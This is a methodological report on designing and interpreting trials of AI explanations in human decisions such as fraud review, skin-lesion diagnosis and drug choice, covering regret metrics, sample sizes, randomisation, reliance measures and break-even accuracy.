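regret = [sum of (*β* + *δλ*)*v* over blocked honest payments + sum of *αv* over approved frauds] / [sum of (1 + *λ*)*v* over all honest payments]

The paper gives *α* as −3, presumably because a missed fraud reduces revenue. But the formula adds this term to the losses, so *α* has to be +3. With −3, every missed fraud would make the result look better.

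Take 20 purchases of $100 each, 17 of them honest and 3 fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 17 × $400 = $6,800.

| Decisions | Accuracy | Losses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss one fraud, block two honest customers | 85% | $300 + $160 = $460 | 6.8% |
| Miss two frauds, block nobody honest | 90% | $600 | 8.8% |
| Approve everything | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |

The analyst who misses two frauds is more accurate but costs the merchant more. With these weights, an analyst minimises the merchant's expected cost by blocking any payment whose probability of fraud is above 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. To maximise accuracy, the analyst would block only payments above 50%.

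In the 2024 trial, showing analysts the score raised their accuracy without changing regret much. They blocked fewer honest customers (12.0% instead of 18.7%) but caught almost the same share of frauds (49.3% instead of 48.6%). Regret changed little because most of the merchant's losses came from the frauds they missed.

Measuring regret instead of accuracy also changes how well the analysts appear to perform. At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than every condition in the trial, so by accuracy the merchant would do better without its analysts. But if fraudulent and honest payments are worth about the same on average, approving everything leads to a regret of about 13%, and every condition did better than that.

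The weights are estimates. Amarasinghe and colleagues set them partly by consulting the analysts after the experiment, and their conclusions held when they varied the weights. A bank should agree on the weights before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that wants its explanation to succeed can look for weights that favour it.

### How many cases

Jesus and colleagues planned the last stage of their trial to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. Few explanations are likely to have such a large effect on experienced professionals, so the trial could easily have missed a useful one.

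The 2024 trial used the real fraud rate, so each condition had only about 75 frauds among 500 payments, compared with about 150 among 300 for each explanation in 2021. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. The difference of about seven or eight frauds was not statistically significant. The explanations may have made analysts miss more fraud, had no effect, or helped modestly.

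A more decisive trial would need about 390 frauds in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of frauds caught, at the usual 5% significance level. If 15% of payments are fraudulent, that means about 2,600 payments per condition. A reviewer who handles 150 payments a day would need more than 17 working days for each condition.

A trial large enough to detect small effects may be worth running, because small effects can be valuable. On $100 payments, one percentage point of regret is worth about $3.40 per payment. Sixteen extra seconds of an analyst's time cost about 13 cents at $30 an hour. Even if the merchant keeps only a tenth of its revenue as profit, an explanation that takes 16 seconds to read would pay for itself by reducing regret by 0.4 points. Neither trial could have detected a reduction that small. The 2024 result is good evidence against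 a large benefit from these explanations, but weak evidence against a small one.

A trial would make better use of a limited supply of payments by showing the same ones to different analysts under different conditions, so that no condition gets easier payments by chance. Each analyst should still see each payment only once.

### Who sees which display, and when

Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they could not give explanations to some and withhold them from others. Instead, they randomly assigned payments to conditions, and all three analysts worked through the conditions in sequence. The data-only condition came first and the score second. SHAP was the first of the explanations, and the placebos came last.

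This order is the trial's main weakness besides the number of people. Analysts took longer with SHAP than with random details, but the researchers point out that they may have learned to skip unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the random ones. The analysts had also seen the same kinds of explanation in the 2021 trial. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the three people and for the value of each payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter still slowed the analysts down, but the model could not separate the effect of a display from the effect of its place in the sequence.

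Mixing the conditions by explaining a random half of payments would solve the problem of order but create another. Raji and Liu discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees the score for half of the cases may ignore it. In a simple version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge starts following the score only after seeing it for more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides it for half of them will show no effect, and the court may reject a tool that would have changed every disputed decision if used throughout.

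Habits also develop over time, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of decision aids dealt with this in any way. They calculated how far off a trial can be if it randomises case by case whether people see the AI's answer. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and long use makes people agree with it 20 points more often, whether or not it is right. In their model, showing people its answer on only half of the cases makes this habit half as strong. The trial then misses 10 points of agreement, so it underestimates people's accuracy after long use by 6 points. It also underestimates how much they will over-rely on the AI. If users instead grow tired of false alarms and begin to ignore the AI, the trial makes it look better than it will be.

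Wang and Baiocchi propose to measure these changes by splitting the effect of an aid into parts. The immediate effect is what happens when someone uses the aid for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it on every earlier case, and the two add up to the total effect. An explanation might help at first and then stop helping once reviewers no longer read it, which an average over the whole trial would hide. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. If those who lost it do worse, using it has weakened their own judgement.

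To estimate all of these, a trial can give some people the aid throughout, never give it to others, and have the rest gain or lose it on different dates. This design needs many people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, it estimated the average effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least 175 decision-makers when habits had a strong influence, and nearly 3,700 when their influence was weak. For smaller groups, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomly assigning each person to have the aid for the whole trial or not at all.

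Three reviewers are too few even for that, because one unusually good reviewer could decide the result. The best compromise is probably to give each reviewer every display in long blocks and rotate the order:

| Reviewer | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score only | Explanation | Placebo |
| B | Explanation | Placebo | Score only |
| C | Placebo | Score only | Explanation |

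Each display then appears once in every position, so reviewers' improvement with practice does not favour any of them. The bank can leave out the first day or two of each block, while reviewers get used to the change. Some influence will still carry over. For example, reviewer C may learn from the placebo to ignore explanations. Colleagues who share an office will also talk about what they see. Where this matters, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites, which a bank with several review centres could do.

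### Long runs of similar cases

People in experiments usually make dozens of similar decisions in a row. In Bansal and colleagues' study, for example, they judged 50 reviews. If people become less careful as they go on, some of the over-reliance in these experiments may come from the repetition.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied this question with 47 people. Each participant read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation, with an AI's prediction on the screen. Some participants also saw highlighted words. The AI made exactly one mistake in every block of five biographies, so the researchers could track over-reliance throughout the session.

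People became less careful as the session went on. In the fitted trends for those who did all 50 tasks in one session, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10, and the share who accepted the AI's wrong answer rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. An experiment with ten biographies would therefore have found noticeably less over-reliance than one with fifty, using the same people and AI.

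The cause is less clear. Other participants received the biographies five at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between sets. If fatigue were the cause, the breaks should have made them rely on the AI less, but there was no clear improvement. Over-reliance rose in this group too when people saw highlighted words and fell slightly when they did not, though the groups were too small for much confidence in that contrast. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. Another possibility is that people come to trust an AI more as they use it, in which case over-reliance would also rise at work.

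Whether a long run of cases distorts a trial depends on the job. A fraud reviewer with 150 payments a day makes similar decisions for hours, so a trial of 20 payments would probably underestimate over-reliance. For a doctor who consults an AI about a few patients a day, a session of 50 cases could exaggerate over-reliance. The trial should match the usual pace of work, including interruptions, and randomise the order of cases so that difficult ones don't pile up at the end. Researchers should also record each case's position and compare early decisions with late ones. If an explanation helps on the first 30 payments of the day but not on the last 30, showing it on fewer payments might work better than redesigning it.

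## Measuring understanding, confidence and reliance

A trial with well-chosen groups and cases can still mislead a bank if the researchers measure the wrong thing, because a display can do well on one measure and badly on another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people rely on AI, found that 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured agreement with the AI. Nearly all the studies also collected ratings, most often of confidence or trust.

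### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", on a 5- or 7-point scale. The answers show how people feel about a system, which may affect whether they keep using it. They are less useful for predicting what people do with its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

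Researchers cannot learn from a questionnaire whether people rely on an AI at the right times, even if it predicts reliance perfectly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with an AI's answer. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its answer when they had been wrong, but also more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. Trust was about the same with the highlights (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without them (4.45), but the highlights seemed to change people's decisions, which researchers would have missed if they had measured only trust.

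### Predicting the AI's answer

In simulatability tests, people predict a model's answers. This is a proxy task, an easier or cheaper substitute for the decision the AI is meant to support. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran a proxy task and the real task with the same material to see whether the same explanation did better in both.

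Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 12 meals and another kind for the other 12. One kind showed four similar plates whose fat content was available to the AI. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 65 people saw the AI's answer and explanation and decided for themselves.

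| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Real task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

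People preferred and trusted the explanation that showed similar plates in the proxy task, and the one that listed ingredients in the real task. Yet in the real task, they were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. A designer who followed people's preferences in the real task would have chosen the list of ingredients and lost 15 points of accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong.

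Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people must study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can skip the explanation and accept the answer when making a decision. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking through their reasoning probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. A bank that asks reviewers to think aloud in a pilot study may therefore find that they read more carefully than they will at work.

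The evidence against proxy tasks is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The two explanations tied on correct predictions in the proxy task and did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on the real task. The proxy task failed to reveal the difference in how well people caught errors, but only its ratings pointed to the wrong explanation. Each person saw only about three AI mistakes with each explanation, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

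In one comparison, the group with lower trust in the AI was also less accurate. A separate group of 19 people did the real task with the AI's answers but no explanations. They trusted the AI less than people with explanations did (3.17 against 3.56), and their accuracy was lower (68% against 74%).

### Confidence

Confidence is the analyst's estimate of how likely a decision is to be right. An analyst is well calibrated if 80% of the decisions they make with 80% confidence turn out to be right. To check this, analysts must state their confidence as a percentage. On a scale from 1 to 5, nobody can tell whether a rating of 4 is too high for someone who is right half the time.

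Confidence can be well calibrated and still not help anyone find mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 payments and get 85 right. The first reports 85% confidence every time. The second reports 90% on 80 payments, of which 72 are right, and 65% on the other 20, of which 13 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second reviewer's confidence helps the bank find mistakes, because a senior colleague who checks the 20 doubtful payments will see seven of the 15 errors. The reviewers' Brier scores differ only slightly (0.128 and 0.118), so a trial should also report how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong.

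Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, measured separately how an AI's answer and its explanation affected people's confidence. Each of their 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of patterns. They answered each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation, which was either a heatmap or a written rationale.

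| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. The fraud analysts at the online merchant also felt more confident with explanations but did not make better decisions.

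The rise in confidence was only a fifth of a point, and the explanation may not have caused all of it. Every participant saw an explanation before answering for the third time, so some may have felt surer just from looking at the puzzle again. A comparison with a group that answered three times without an explanation would have shown how much of the rise came from the explanation.

Researchers can also make mistakes when reporting confidence. Schemmer and colleagues write that highlights raised people's confidence more, but their results table shows a smaller rise with highlights (0.06 points) than without them (0.19).

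### Decision time

Decision time is an ambiguous sign of how carefully people think. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on a payment may be checking the device log or struggling to read a badly designed chart. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds may have spotted the decisive fact or skipped the explanation.

Comparing review times on right and wrong flags reduces the ambiguity. Suppose reviewers take 60 seconds on both without an explanation. If an explanation cuts this to 45 seconds on right flags and raises it to 80 seconds on wrong ones, reviewers are probably noticing problems. If another explanation cuts both times to 45 seconds, they may be reading less. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the second explanation would look better on average time alone, at 45 seconds per payment against 52 for the first.

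Medians are also useful, because a single ten-minute phone call adds 30 seconds to the average time for 20 payments.

### Agreement and switching

Agreement with the AI is easy to count, but it includes cases where the analyst would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose the model is wrong on 30 payments, and the analysts reviewing them had made the same mistake on 10 before seeing its answer. They keep those 10 answers and switch to the model's answer on 12 of the other 20. They then agree with 22 of the model's 30 mistakes, but they changed their answer to match the model's on only 12.

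Schemmer and colleagues therefore record a first answer and count only the cases where it differs from the AI's. They calculate two scores:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the analyst switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the analyst began wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where the analyst kept their own answer, out of those where the analyst began right and the AI was wrong.

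In an invented example, the reviewers and the model at first disagree on 80 payments. The model is right about 60 of them, and the reviewers are right about the other 20.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right | 45 of 60 (75%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Held when the model was wrong | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 53 | 56 |

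With the explanation, the reviewers make three more correct decisions but catch three fewer of the model's mistakes. As with the forcing designs, the net effect depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right in 40 cases and wrong in 40, the reviewers would gain four correct decisions and lose six.

The two scores also show whether the reviewers improve on the model's decisions. On these 80 payments, copying the model would give 60 correct decisions. The reviewers do better only if they catch more of the model's mistakes than they reject of its right answers. They catch 8 mistakes and reject 15 right answers without the explanation, and catch 5 and reject 9 with it, so copying the model would be better in both cases.

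Real explanations can have the same mixed effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations. But they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanations. The size of that drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1% to 25%).

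Combining the scores for following right advice and overruling wrong advice into one figure can hide a trade-off between them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

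In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the highlights raised the rate of switching to right advice from 29.6% to 38.9% (*p* = 0.05). The rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not significant. They conclude that people were not simply following the AI more, because then the second rate would have fallen significantly. This conclusion is too strong because, given the uncertainty in the results, the second rate could have fallen by as much as 10 points, about the size of the gain in the first. Each person judged only 16 reviews, so each score depended on roughly four cases per person.

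The scores also leave out cases where the analyst and the AI make the same mistake, so they don't count it when an explanation helps the analyst notice that mistake. They require analysts to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, may make them less open to it. If the bank doesn't plan to make reviewers decide first at work, it can estimate what they would have decided from the decisions of colleagues who saw the same payments without the model. This estimate is less exact because colleagues also disagree with each other.

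### Following too often or following at the wrong times

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in studies of people working with an AI's help. The studies often find that these people do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, but also that they accept many of its mistakes, which suggests that they follow it too much.

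They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare three levels of performance:

- *R* is the best anyone could do by choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's in each case.
- *R*ᵐ is the best anyone could do while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- *B* is how well the person actually did.

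The reliance loss, *R* − *R*ᵐ, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the discrimination loss, *R*ᵐ − *B*, comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between *R* and the result of always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better.

For the 80 payments above, assume that an ideal user could tell exactly when the model is right. The losses, in numbers of decisions, are:

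| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Times the reviewers followed the model | 57 | 66 |
| Best possible result (*R*) | 80 | 80 |
| Best result with that many follows (*R*ᵐ) | 77 | 74 |
| Actual result (*B*) | 53 | 56 |
| Reliance loss | 3 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 24 | 18 |

Without the explanation, the reviewers rely on the model slightly too little by this definition, because they follow it 57 times and an ideal user would follow it 60 times. They still accept 12 of its 20 mistakes, which looks like over-reliance. Nearly all of their loss comes from following the model on the wrong payments, so telling them to trust it less would not fix the problem.

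The discrimination loss falls from 24 to 18 with the explanation, although the reviewers have not become better at choosing when to follow the model. Someone who followed the model on all 80 payments would have no discrimination loss, because they would make no choices. A fairer comparison is with reviewers who follow the model as often as the real ones do, but at random. On average, they would get 48.5 decisions right without the explanation and 53 with it. The real reviewers get 4.5 more right than that without the explanation, but only 3 more with it.

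Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse the law school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, both with and without explanations. This suggests that information about the kinds of question the AI gets wrong would have helped more than a statement about its overall accuracy.

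The method can also reveal effects that don't show up in accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who saw the AI's prediction at once and those who first made their own. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognise bad advice.

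### A result that changed in revision

Cohen and colleagues ran a second puzzle experiment to see which kind of help lets people catch an AI's mistakes. They split 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written rationale, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option. Each person in these four groups saw six right answers and four wrong ones from the AI. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

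People who saw rationales recovered from 16% of the AI's errors, and people who saw probabilities recovered from 38%. In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues reported a highly significant difference between the groups (*p* < .001) and wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors. In the revised version, they report no significant difference (*p* = .055).

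The first test had the same statistic as the test for overall accuracy, so one of the two was probably a copying error. It also covered six groups, although only four groups of people had seen an AI's answer. The fifth group worked alone and had no AI errors to recover from. The sixth was a calculation of what would happen if a computer accepted the AI's answer when the AI strongly favoured one option and otherwise used the person's answer. The human answers in that calculation came from the 20 people who had seen probabilities, so the test counted them twice. The revised test compares only the four groups that saw the AI's answers.

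A *p*-value of .055 does not show that the displays work equally well. If they did, differences this large would turn up about one time in 18. The study was also too small to be conclusive. With 20 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Each person faced only four wrong answers, so luck alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 22 points. The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of 20 points or more.

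Both "suppress" and "had no effect" are too strong for this result. It is more accurate to give both recovery rates and add that the four groups did not differ significantly. "Suppress" also implies a comparison with people who saw only the AI's answer, but the gap between 16% and 38% is between people who saw rationales and people who saw probabilities.

The revision's appendix describes another problem, which a larger sample would not solve. The researchers chose each group's puzzles separately. The rationale group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probability group saw answers from a network specialised for this kind of puzzle. Some of the wrong answers may simply have been more tempting than others.

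Written rationales did much better on questions from the law school admission exam. People who saw rationales from ChatGPT-5 answered 72.5% correctly, against 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They also recovered from more errors (47.5% against 27.5%). The accuracy result is more secure than the error recovery result, because the paper again gives the same test statistic for both, even in the revision. The researchers asked the model to comment on every answer option, which may have helped people compare the options.

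Cohen and colleagues conclude that ratings are poor predictors of performance, but their own ratings don't clearly support this. In both group comparisons, people were most accurate with the form of help they rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust, which was the probabilities on the puzzles and the rationales on the exam questions. Ratings seem to predict performance in some tasks and not in others, so a bank can't know whether they do for its own display until it has measured decisions as well.

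### Signs of over-reliance during a conversation

A reviewer may ask an assistant several questions before deciding, and the final decision doesn't show where the conversation went wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in logs of the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and checked how many ended up in people's final work.

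People who over-relied less read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had verified the chatbot's answer. They also moved around the page in more detail and often edited text after pasting it. People who over-relied more tended to:

- skip the initial reading and copy and paste often
- return to the chatbot's answer again and again
- jump to prominent parts of the page instead of looking for specific passages
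- hesitate over a wrong answer, ask a follow-up question and then accept it anyway

The last pattern is the most relevant to explanation dialogues. In a log, a follow-up question looks like healthy doubt, but it may only give the chatbot another chance to persuade. Counting questions is therefore a poor measure of critical thinking unless researchers also record whether the reply contained anything the person could check and whether they checked it.

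These signs are correlations from a setting that encouraged reliance. The participants, whose average age was 22, were told to use the chatbot and had time limits that made it hard to finish without it. At work, copying an assistant's words does not always mean accepting its conclusion. The university security analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study often kept some of the assistant's text while rejecting its verdict.

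A bank can find out which signs matter for its own reviewers by planting errors in copies of old cases and comparing the logs of reviewers who catch them with the logs of those who don't. It can also use the logs to choose a remedy. If two reviewers accept the same wrong flag, one may never have opened the device log, while the other may have opened it but overlooked the login time. Putting the entry on the main screen would help the first reviewer, and highlighting the time would help the second.

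## Telling information from reassurance in the results

Suppose that in the bank's trial, reviewers who saw the explanation were right 3 percentage points more often than reviewers who saw only the model's answer. To find out whether the explanation informed or merely reassured them, the bank has to compare the two groups separately on the payments the model judged correctly and on the payments it got wrong.

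### Gains, losses and the break-even accuracy

Call the explanation's gain in accuracy *g* on cases where the AI is right, and its loss *l* on cases where the AI is wrong. Both are differences from the recommendation-only condition. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the net gain is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

When *g* and *l* are both positive, this is zero at *p* = *l*/(*g* + *l*), the break-even accuracy. The explanation helps on average if the AI is more accurate than that and does harm if it is less accurate. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a more or less accurate AI, which may not be true if they notice the difference. If the explanation also makes people more accurate when the AI is wrong, *l* is negative, and the explanation helps however accurate the AI is.

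When a decision has only two options, such as blocking or approving, a reviewer has followed the model if both are right or both are wrong. So *g* is how much an explanation increases the rate at which reviewers follow the model when it is right, and *l* is the same increase when it is wrong. *g* is larger than *l* if the explanation informs reviewers, and the two are about equal if it only reassures them.

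In trials with more than two possible answers, accuracy may not show whether people followed the AI's advice. A doctor who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. These trials should therefore also count how often people adopt the AI's answer.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent medical trials. In it, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about exactly ten of the 12. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some people also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written rationale from the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage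 points, compared with people's judgements without AI.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026. The published figures are the same for the rationale and the bare answer, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

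Subtracting the first row from the last isolates the rationale's effect. The rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 points when it was wrong. At the AI's accuracy of 83.3%, the net gain is 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5, or about 2.9 points. The break-even accuracy is 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or 57.5%.

So the rationale improved the average but didn't help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw it followed the AI's right answers 4.8 points more often and its wrong answers 6.5 points more often. The heatmaps and similar images had the same effect, but smaller. Anyone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that fuller explanations made people better at judging when to believe the AI.

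It is less clear that the rationale was a bad idea. The same figures imply that the bare answer would leave people less accurate than no AI if the AI were right less than 63% of the time. With a rationale, the threshold is 61%. So if people kept responding in the same way, adding the rationale would raise average accuracy whenever this AI was accurate enough to be worth showing. The case against the rationale has to rest on the harm done by the AI's mistakes. If losing a right answer to one of the AI's errors does more than 3.7 times as much harm as gaining a right answer elsewhere does good, adding the rationale does net harm even when the AI is right 83.3% of the time.

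Harms like that are plausible for skin cancer. Averaged over all four kinds of help, the AI raised accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles, which implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. It mostly prevented false alarms, which usually do much less harm than missed melanomas. A trial meant to guide a choice like this should report *g* and *l* separately for each kind of mistake.

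The break-even figure is also imprecise, because each person saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues put the rationale's extra loss at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the gain stays at 4.8 points, that interval means the break-even accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. It is fairly safe to conclude that the rationale made people more vulnerable to the AI's errors, but the break-even accuracy is too imprecise to base a decision on.

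Some evidence suggests why rationales were so persuasive. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people who saw a rationale did about 12 points better than people who saw a heatmap, so well-written rationales convinced people even when the reasoning was bad. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article on the trial, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

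The rationales seldom contained invented details. In one case, the AI labelled a harmless mole a melanoma, and the rationale was that its two halves differed in shape. Unusual but harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, so a careful reader who checked the photograph would have found the statement roughly true and trusted the wrong answer more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious rationale might do less harm.

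### Physicians with the same kinds of help

The trial's 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed in diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Its answer alone raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and its answer with a rationale raised it by 17.7. On average, the physicians did best with only the answer, as Zewe reports, but the difference between the two gains may be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the rationale to 4 points better.

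Wrong answers from the AI hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall against bad advice. The accuracy figures are weak evidence of this, because accuracy of one image in nine cannot fall much and does not change when a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another.

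Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. But this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Each participant saw only two or three wrong answers from the AI, so someone who ignored the AI but could not diagnose those images would also count as deferential. This may partly explain why deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's answer.

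A study of ear infections offers better support for the idea that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students judged pictures of eardrums with made-up AI advice. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate, so their accuracy had the furthest to fall, but wrong suggestions did not mislead them. The study tested advice in general, so it does not show whether a persuasive rationale would have misled them.

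Rationales may also have helped the dermatology trial's physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI. Part of that improvement may come from the AI's answer rather than the rationale. But when the AI was wrong, the other kinds of help weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, while rationales did not. If this result holds up, a clinic could refer patients to a specialist when the physician's confidence is low.

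Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before making their own judgement. Among physicians who saw rationales, seeing the answer first raised the share who were deferential by 19 points. With roughly 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people. Lay people who saw the answer first were also more deferential, by an average of 8.4 points, but the difference was not significant. Everyone judged each image both with and without the AI's answer on the screen, and the order made no significant difference to their accuracy by the end of the case. These results only weakly support having people commit to an answer first.

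### Medical students choosing a drug

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in China on questions about prescriptions. Each student answered 15 questions by spreading 100 points across five possible drugs, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, and half of the students also saw the reasons for it. The study measured accuracy as the share of points placed on the right drug, which is not quite the same as the share of correct decisions.

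When the AI was right, explanations raised students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The net gain was 3.3 points, and the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right 44% of the time. This break-even point is lower than in the skin trial, partly because a wrong answer without reasons had already reduced students' accuracy in identifying the right drug to 14.3%, leaving little room for explanations to lower it further.

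The average combines two very different situations, depending on whether the student's first answer was right:

| First answer | Accuracy when the AI was right, without → with explanation | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without → with explanation | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% | 96% |
| Wrong | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% | 9% |

Students who first chose the right drug gained almost nothing from an explanation when the AI was right, and lost 14 points when it was wrong. The overall averages imply that the AI was right on about 84% of these questions, so explanations lowered students' scores on them by around 2 points. On the questions students first got wrong, the AI was right only about 61% of the time, but explanations still raised their scores by around 8 points.

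No system can determine in advance which row applies to a particular decision. But a bank knows which of its reviewers are usually right, and the most experienced ones will be in the first row more often. Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations mainly to less competent users. They estimate that this would achieve 75% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% if everyone got explanations. They extrapolated from one experiment with students to worldwide medical practice, so their figures are best taken as a reason to test the idea.

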